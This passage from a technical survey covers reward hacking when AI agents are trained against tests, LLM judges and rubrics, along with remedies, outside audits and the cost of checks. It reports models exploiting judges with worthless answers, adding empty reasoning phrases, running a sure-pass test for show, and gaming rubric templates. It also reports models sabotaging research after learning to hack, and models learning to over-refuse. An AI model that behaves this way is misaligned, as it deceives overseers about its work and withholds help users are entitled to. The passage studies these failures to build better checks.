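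The best evidence for stronger tests is still Snowflake's experiment, in which training against strengthened tests produced a more accurate model in fewer steps. A verifier can also generate new inputs after the run. Sun and colleagues' verifier did this in the eigenvalue task and detected a pass that the agent had obtained by hacking.

Another remedy is meant to limit what the model learns from any loopholes that remain. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes a 2025 Anthropic study which found that learning to hack in real coding environments also led the model to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging research. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The remedy therefore prevents only the side effects of hacking, and the model still fails to do the task.

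### Which of a judge's mistakes a model finds

A judge can spoil training without any hacking, as the poorly calibrated one in the SWE-RM experiments did. When a model does exploit a judge, the judge's accuracy turns out to be a bad guide to the risk. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a judge as the only reward. Judges of this kind sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone symbol or a bare claim to be correct. For each such trick, they calculated its exposure before training:

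exposure = N × (share of responses that use the trick) × (share of those that the judge accepts),

where N is the number of responses per training step, 256 in these runs. A trick in 1% of responses that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 1.5, meaning 1.5 rewarded uses per step. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.2% of responses has an exposure of about 0.5, so the first should spread sooner.

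The model came to exploit the judge with a trick in 12 of 36 main runs. The first trick to spread was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was also the trick the judge accepted most often in only 6. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in one of three.

None of this happened on easy problems, and the way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why. If a hacked answer is the only one accepted in a group of eight, its advantage is about 4.6 times what it would be if five correct answers also passed, and each of those correct answers would get the same advantage as the hacked one. Low success rates are therefore harmful in training for much the same reason as in sampling, since few correct answers compete with the false acceptances.

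Lyu and colleagues added examples of the tricks to the fine-tuning data for these runs because exploitation was rare without them. Before any fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses used one of the tricks, and three control runs without the added examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The added examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. In six further runs they made up only 3% to 3.8%, and exploitation still followed in all six.

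Blocking a known trick may just lead the model to another one. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one trick, and each time the model went on to exploit a different one. They had correctly predicted the replacement before training in three of the four runs.

Judges can also teach a model to decline questions it should attempt. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to study models that either answer a factual question or decline. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question only. Consistent false rejections did far more harm. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model then refused 98% of new questions of that kind. Changing only those 12 verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The category was too small for the effect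 to show in overall accuracy or abstention rates.

The model learned very little of what the judge knew, correcting about one more answer per hundred questions. Yue rewarded whichever answer most of the untrained model's own samples agreed on, which achieved the same reward as using an answer key and kept the lost category. This method suits short factual answers, but counting votes is harder for coding agents because two of them rarely write the same patch.

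### When a rubric stops measuring quality

A check that compares an answer with its sources will always pass a sentence copied from one of them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained models to write long answers from retrieved passages. With ordinary GRPO, the Llama models copied increasingly during training, while the Qwen models increasingly refused to answer, up to 29% of the time for one of them. Penalising copying made the answers shorter and emptier, and 47.2% of the resulting refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least in part. Rewarding sentences the model had written itself reduced copying early in training and kept it low, with longer answers and fewer refusals than before training. But the model overcorrected slightly, answering most of the questions that the untrained model had rightly refused. On those questions, a judge usually preferred the refusal.

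The same thing can happen to many rubric criteria at once. For example, a tidy summary at the top of every answer satisfies "well organised" whatever the answer contains. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to separate test questions.

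Both judges' scores rose at first. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount can't explain this pattern, because its scores would be raised equally throughout training. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the answers changed, but the answers themselves suggest reward hacking. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on the scientific questions every answer ran to the length limit.

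The remedy is to drop some of the criteria at random at each step. If m_k is 1 for a criterion kept in this step and 0 for one left out, the reward is

R = Σ m_k w_k s_k / Σ m_k w_k,

with weights w_k and marks s_k. All attempts at a question in the same step face the same criteria, since otherwise GRPO would be comparing scores from different rubrics. A template that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing extra on the steps that leave it out. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

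| Criteria dropped per step | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On the scientific questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, against 21.5 points with none dropped. Stopping at the right time would have helped more. The ordinary model's best checkpoint scored 67.5, about 10 points above the late average of the best dropout run. (Peaks are slightly flattering, because each is the highest of about 30 measurements.)

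Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria state the same requirement and each is dropped with probability 0.5, all three are dropped together on only 12.5% of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping them together, which improved the scores further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because the model was learning to game those criteria.

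A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems. In the first, the training judge marks criteria as met when stronger judges do not. In the second, even strong judges using the rubric prefer answers that judges without it rate worse overall. Both judges in the dropout study graded with rubrics, so comparing them is better suited to detecting the first problem than the second.

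### Steps for show

Execution traces seem harder to fake than a closing message, but the agent still chooses the actions they record. If the harness rewards a clean last test run, the agent can finish by running one test that is sure to pass. Refusing to answer was a similar shortcut under Elkoussy and Perez's evidence rule, although their models hadn't been trained against that rule.

There is little direct evidence on what happens when agents train against trace scores. The closest evidence comes from two of the runs by Lyu and colleagues. One of the tricks planted in these runs was a phrase that announced a thought process, with no thoughts after it. The judge accepted this phrase as correct on 86% of problems. A different trick spread first because the model used it more often, but the empty phrase had replaced it by step 300 in both runs. The model was answering mathematics problems,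 and a judge that reads a full agent log may be harder to fool.

Rewarding a measure of whether written reasoning affects the answer may not help much either. Researchers measure this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, or replacing it with filler, and then checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't rely on the reasoning. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), optimising for one of these tests did not reliably improve results on the others. For example, optimising for the inserted-mistake test changed the result of the cutting-short test by −0.002, with an interval from −0.042 to +0.036.

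Step values may offer a way around this. A step added for show doesn't change the agent's chance of success, so V(t) − V(t − 1) is about zero and the step gets no credit. However, this doesn't reduce the method's cost or its dependence on the final check.

### Audits from outside the training loop

All of these failures raise the training score, so finding them requires a second measure that the model isn't trained against. Some audits can happen before training starts. Lyu and colleagues estimated how often their model used each trick from 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of what one training run generates. Their method covers only tricks the auditor has listed, and it predicts only the first trick to spread.

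During training, the audit needs to resemble the situations in which hacking increases the reward. The model that Qi and colleagues trained was very hard to identify as misaligned from ordinary behavioural tests. Anthropic also reports that its audits before release gave no warning of the misbehaviour behind several real security incidents. It has since added a test with a misconfigured hacking exercise in which the model can score only by breaking the rules. Planted files like those of Roth and colleagues could serve the same purpose in coding tasks. Results also need to be broken down by category, or the average will hide a loss like the one Yue found.

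An audit is no longer independent if training uses its score as the reward. Using the score only to choose a checkpoint is much safer. Picking one of the 30 checkpoints in the dropout study passes on at most five bits of information about the stronger judge, so the model has little opportunity to learn that judge's mistakes.

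## What each signal costs

Stronger tests, second judges and outside audits all cost money. Some costs come once, such as building the environment a task runs in, writing and auditing its tests, or labelling the data that trains a judge. Others recur with every attempt, which means running the agent and then executing the tests or having a judge read the trajectory. If S is the set-up cost, r the cost of running the agent once and c the cost of checking one attempt, N attempts cost

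S + N(r + c).

### Building a check

In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a team of models to turn past GitHub changes into coding tasks, each with a container and a test script. They spent $891,000 on 45,320 environments, or $19.66 each. Many of the tasks were too easy or impossible, so they spent another $576,000 on sampling attempts and screening, which left about 9,000 environments. The total comes to about $163 per remaining environment, although it also covers about 13,000 trajectories for training.

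Getting the software to run at all can be much cheaper, though a repository that runs still needs tests. In *EnvAgent* (2026), one agent using GPT-4.1 made 21 of 54 scientific repositories executable, at an average of $0.75 per try, or $1.93 per success.

Tasks made by people cost far more. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, and several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, though hundreds of tasks may share one copy. Revising the grader adds to the expense, because it takes many rounds before models stop gaming it.

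The order of the checks on a new task also affects their total cost. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026) runs automatic checks first, so human reviewers see only the tasks that pass. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reruns each task three times and drops any whose test results change.

Some set-up work continues for as long as the tasks are in use, because tasks can drift after they are written and need repair. Of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that Buchanan and colleagues found defective, 43% had drifted.

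### Checking an attempt

Running the agent usually costs much more than checking its work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), 2,000 coding attempts cost about $1,600, or $0.80 each. Computer-use agents can cost even more to run. Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark extends OSWorld, note that one pass over OSWorld's roughly 300 tasks can cost thousands of dollars.

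Judges are cheap by comparison. Li and colleagues estimate that grading 38,382 coding trajectories with GPT-4o would cost about $2,750, or 7 cents each. The relabelling pipeline in *AgentHER* (2026) costs about a tenth of a cent per trajectory, even with two judges. Li and colleagues' own trace score takes 43 milliseconds of processor time per trajectory, so scoring the whole CoderForge-Preview corpus could cost just 10 to 20 cents.

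A judge costs more the more it reads. One evaluation in *Meta-Harness* can produce 10 million tokens of logs, which would cost about $26 to read at the GPT-4o rate. Judges that read whole trajectories, like SWE-RM, also need a long context window. Comparing candidates in pairs multiplies the amount a judge reads, so it matters that the pivot tournament avoids about two-thirds of the comparisons.

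Running tests takes time but little money. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025), testing patches for SWE-bench Verified took about 12 hours on a 12-core server. If that covers one patch per task, each patch took about 86 seconds. At the cloud prices Li and colleagues assume, that much server time costs one or two cents. Starting a container can take as long as the tests, about 90 seconds in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026). That paper replaces containers with a lighter sandbox, which also cuts the storage for SWE-bench Verified from 605 to 89 gigabytes.

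Scoring an attempt takes little time compared with running the agent. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) timed 7,680 attempts during reinforcement learning. An attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring it added 41 to 180 seconds, depending on whether the reward came from tests, a simple trained judge or a judge that explores the repository.

### When a check is cheaper than a judge

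Suppose a check costs S to set up and c per attempt, while a judge needs no set-up and costs j per attempt. The agent's own cost is the same either way, so the check is cheaper once

N > S / (j − c),

provided j is greater than c. The table uses the figures above, with c at one cent.

| Set-up cost of the check | Judge's cost per attempt | Attempts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $19.66 (built by models) | $0.07 | 328 |
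| $163 (built by models, then screened) | $0.07 | 2,717 |
| $1,000 (built by people) | $0.07 | 16,667 |
| $19.66 (built by models) | $1.00 | 20 |
| any | $0.001 | never |

N counts attempts at a single task, because each task needs its own check. Best@N experiments typically use 3 to 26 attempts per task, so the 7-cent judge is cheaper for choosing the best attempt in every row where it appears. Reinforcement learning uses many more attempts, which Redwood Research roughly estimates at 100 to 1,000 per hard task. That is enough for the cheapest check to cost less than the judge, but not enough for the checks built by people to do so.

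The formula can overstate the cost of tests, because an agent that writes code usually needs a working environment anyway to run it. When Zeng and colleagues took the environments away from four strong models, their success rates on three benchmarks fell by 7.1 points on average. If the environment has to exist regardless, only the cost of writing the tests belongs in S. More tests may then also be better value than more attempts, as R2E-Gym's extra test-writing runs showed.

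A trained judge takes work to set up, but can then be used on many tasks. Zeng and colleagues trained theirs on 3,700 issues with labels from executed tests, and it then scored patches in other repositories without running any code. A model trained with the judge's scores as its reward solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for one trained with real tests. However, the judge compares each patch with a reference solution, so it can grade training attempts at solved issues but can't select among attempts at a new one.

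Above all, the formula assumes the check and the judge are equally accurate. Saving six cents means little if the cheaper signal discards correct attempts that cost 80 cents each to produce.

### Comparing actions only where it matters

Selecting among three finished attempts means paying for all three. The alternative in *SWE-VERIFIER* is to run one attempt and compare possible actions along the way, but doing this at every step is also expensive. Suppose reading the history makes up 80% of an agent's cost and writing 20%, and rereading the same text costs a fifth of the normal price. With three candidate actions at every step, reading costs 0.8 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) and writing costs 0.2 × 3, for a total of 1.72 times the original cost. If the agent's own model also scores the candidates, the total is about 2.92 times.

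Better actions shorten the run, which offsets some of this. To break even, runs would have to be 42% shorter with a free verifier and 66% shorter with the agent's own model as the verifier. Zou and colleagues observed reductions of at most 19%. If the agent compares actions at only 5% of steps, the required reductions fall to 3% and 9%.

A preliminary study tested when in a run it is worth comparing candidate actions. Comparing them only in the final phase, about 4% of all steps, gave a success rate of 76.6%. Comparing them at every fifth step gave 75.0%, slightly below the 75.5% with no comparisons. This is modest evidence that timing matters, because each setting was tested only once and the two schedules differed by eight tasks out of 500.

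In the finished system, the small 4-billion-parameter model scores each proposed action from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold such as 0.2, the agent takes the action. If not, the harness samples alternatives, the same model scores three candidates, and the agent takes the best. For example, if D's agent proposed editing the wrong line, a score of 0.1 would trigger a comparison that might include the right line.

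Zou and colleagues built the training data in four steps:

1. They collected 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on SWE-smith tasks.
2. At each step of these runs, they sampled five possible actions from weaker and stronger models and removed near-duplicates.
3. They replayed each action from the same state and recorded what the environment returned.
4. GPT-5.6 read the run so far, the actions and their results. It then wrote a rubric and gave each action a score.

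This produced about 30,000 scored actions. In use, the small model scores each action before it is executed, so it has to predict the result.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.47% | 1.00 | 72.60% | 1.00 |
| Pick from three finished attempts | 75.85% | 3.50 | 74.30% | 4.19 |
| Every step, agent's own model | 75.27% | 3.35 | 72.67% | 3.99 |
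| Every step, small model | 76.40% | 2.26 | 72.53% | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, small model before training | 76.93% | 1.20 | 73.60% | 1.17 |
| Selected steps, small model after training | 77.20% | 1.09 | 74.27% | 1.13 |

The savings are much clearer than the gains in success rate. Comparing actions at 3% to 4% of steps did at least as well as comparing them at every step, for about half the cost or less. But the trained model beat using no verifier by 1.7 points for both agents, and MiniMax's results without a verifier varied by 1.4 points between runs. Training the small model added only 0.3 points for one agent and 0.7 for the other.

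The score-only version compared actions at only 0.45% of MiniMax's steps, or about once in every five attempts, yet MiniMax solved about seven more tasks with it than with no verifier. That is a large gain from roughly a hundred comparisons, so luck probably contributed. The reported costs are also slightly too low, because Zou and colleagues count the small model as free even though it scores every proposed action.

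More checking can lower the success rate. On a harder subset of 202 tasks, the agent solved 68.48% without a verifier and 67.16% when a trained version of the small model chose every action. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because the training examples contrasted very different actions, while the alternatives one agent proposes at a given step may be nearly the same.

### Stopping failing runs early

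Stopping runs that are going badly can also save compute. If a run is stopped whenever a judge's score falls below a cut-off, scoring every step creates many chances for a false alarm. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the sequence of scores into a statistical test that limits the chance of ever stopping a run that would have succeeded.

The method needs a calibration set of finished runs with their scores and outcomes. From one part of this set, it learns to estimate the chance of success g from the scores up to step k. With π for the overall success rate, the evidence of failure at that step is

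M_k = (1 − g) / g × π / (1 − π).

If half of all runs succeed and the scores so far imply a 10% chance of success, M is 9, meaning these scores are nine times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

The method uses the rest of the calibration set to choose the threshold. It records the highest value M reaches in each successful run and sets the threshold near the top of these maxima. Because each maximum covers a whole run, the threshold accounts for checking M repeatedly during the run. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, it stops at most a share α of successful runs.

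This requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs in the part that sets the threshold. With α = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, the minimum is 49. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the method never stops a run.

Calibrated scores alone don't prevent a cutoff from stopping many successful runs. In an example from the paper, 99% of runs score 0.005 and the other 1% score 0.5, and both scores equal the true chance of success. Each run scoring below 0.01 is unlikely to succeed, but there are so many of them that stopping them all would stop about half of the successful runs.

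The guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so a new agent, harness or mix of tasks requires recalibration. It also requires correct outcome labels. With a lax test suite, the method would protect runs like B's. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the method catches, which depends on how informative the judge's scores are.

On HotpotQA questions, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the method stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. A cut-off of 0.4 on the raw scores stopped 84% of failing runs, but also 60% of successful ones.

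The token savings so far are modest. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, stopping early used 84% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, so each correct answer took only about 2% fewer tokens. The best trade-off that Sadhuka and colleagues report keeps 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens, or about 11% fewer tokens per correct answer. These figures apparently leave out the tokens the judge uses.

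All six datasets covered mathematics or question answering. Stopping long coding runs early could save more, because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, stopping halfway avoids about three-quarters of the input tokens, though discounts for repeated text reduce the money saved.

### Paying for wrong verdicts

A false rejection wastes the computation that produced a correct attempt, while a false acceptance passes the cost on to whoever uses the result. Let L be the harm from accepting one wrong attempt, with p again the agent's success rate and t and f the shares of correct and wrong attempts that pass. Each correct attempt that gets through then costs

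(r + c + (1 − p) f L) / (p t),

leaving out set-up. Take an agent that succeeds half the time and costs $0.87 per attempt, including a 7-cent judge. A lenient judge accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones, and a strict judge accepts 60% and 5%. If a wrong acceptance does $1 of harm, each correct result costs $2.27 with the lenient judge and $2.98 with the strict one. If it wastes $20 of an engineer's time, the costs are $8.60 and $4.57. The strict judge is cheaper once L exceeds about $3.90.

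In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), a judge screens a deployed program-repair agent's patches before engineers see them. On a benchmark of human verdicts, the judge rejected 72 unacceptable patches and 11 acceptable ones. The team that deployed the agent knowingly accepted the loss of some acceptable patches because bad ones waste reviewers' time and can reduce their trust in the system.

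The harm is harder to quantify in training data, but it is easy to see. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 16,000 unfiltered attempts, its SWE-bench Multilingual score stayed at 41.3%. Training on only the quarter that their judge rated highest raised it to 47.7%. The other 12,000 attempts therefore used computation and apparently cancelled the benefit of the highest-rated ones.

A faulty check in reinforcement learning can waste more money on compute than the task cost to build. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize estimates that a long attempt uses about 100,000 tokens, or $1.50 at Grok 4's price, and expects compute spending to reach a few thousand dollars per task. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it benefits from high estimates. Barber and Denain cite its estimate as about $2,400, 12 times the price of a $200 task. If 30% of tasks were broken, as OpenAI estimated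 for SWE-Bench Pro, and training on them taught nothing, an audit that caught them all would be worth up to $720 per task audited. The real value is lower, since Snowflake's model improved even when trained on unrepaired tasks.
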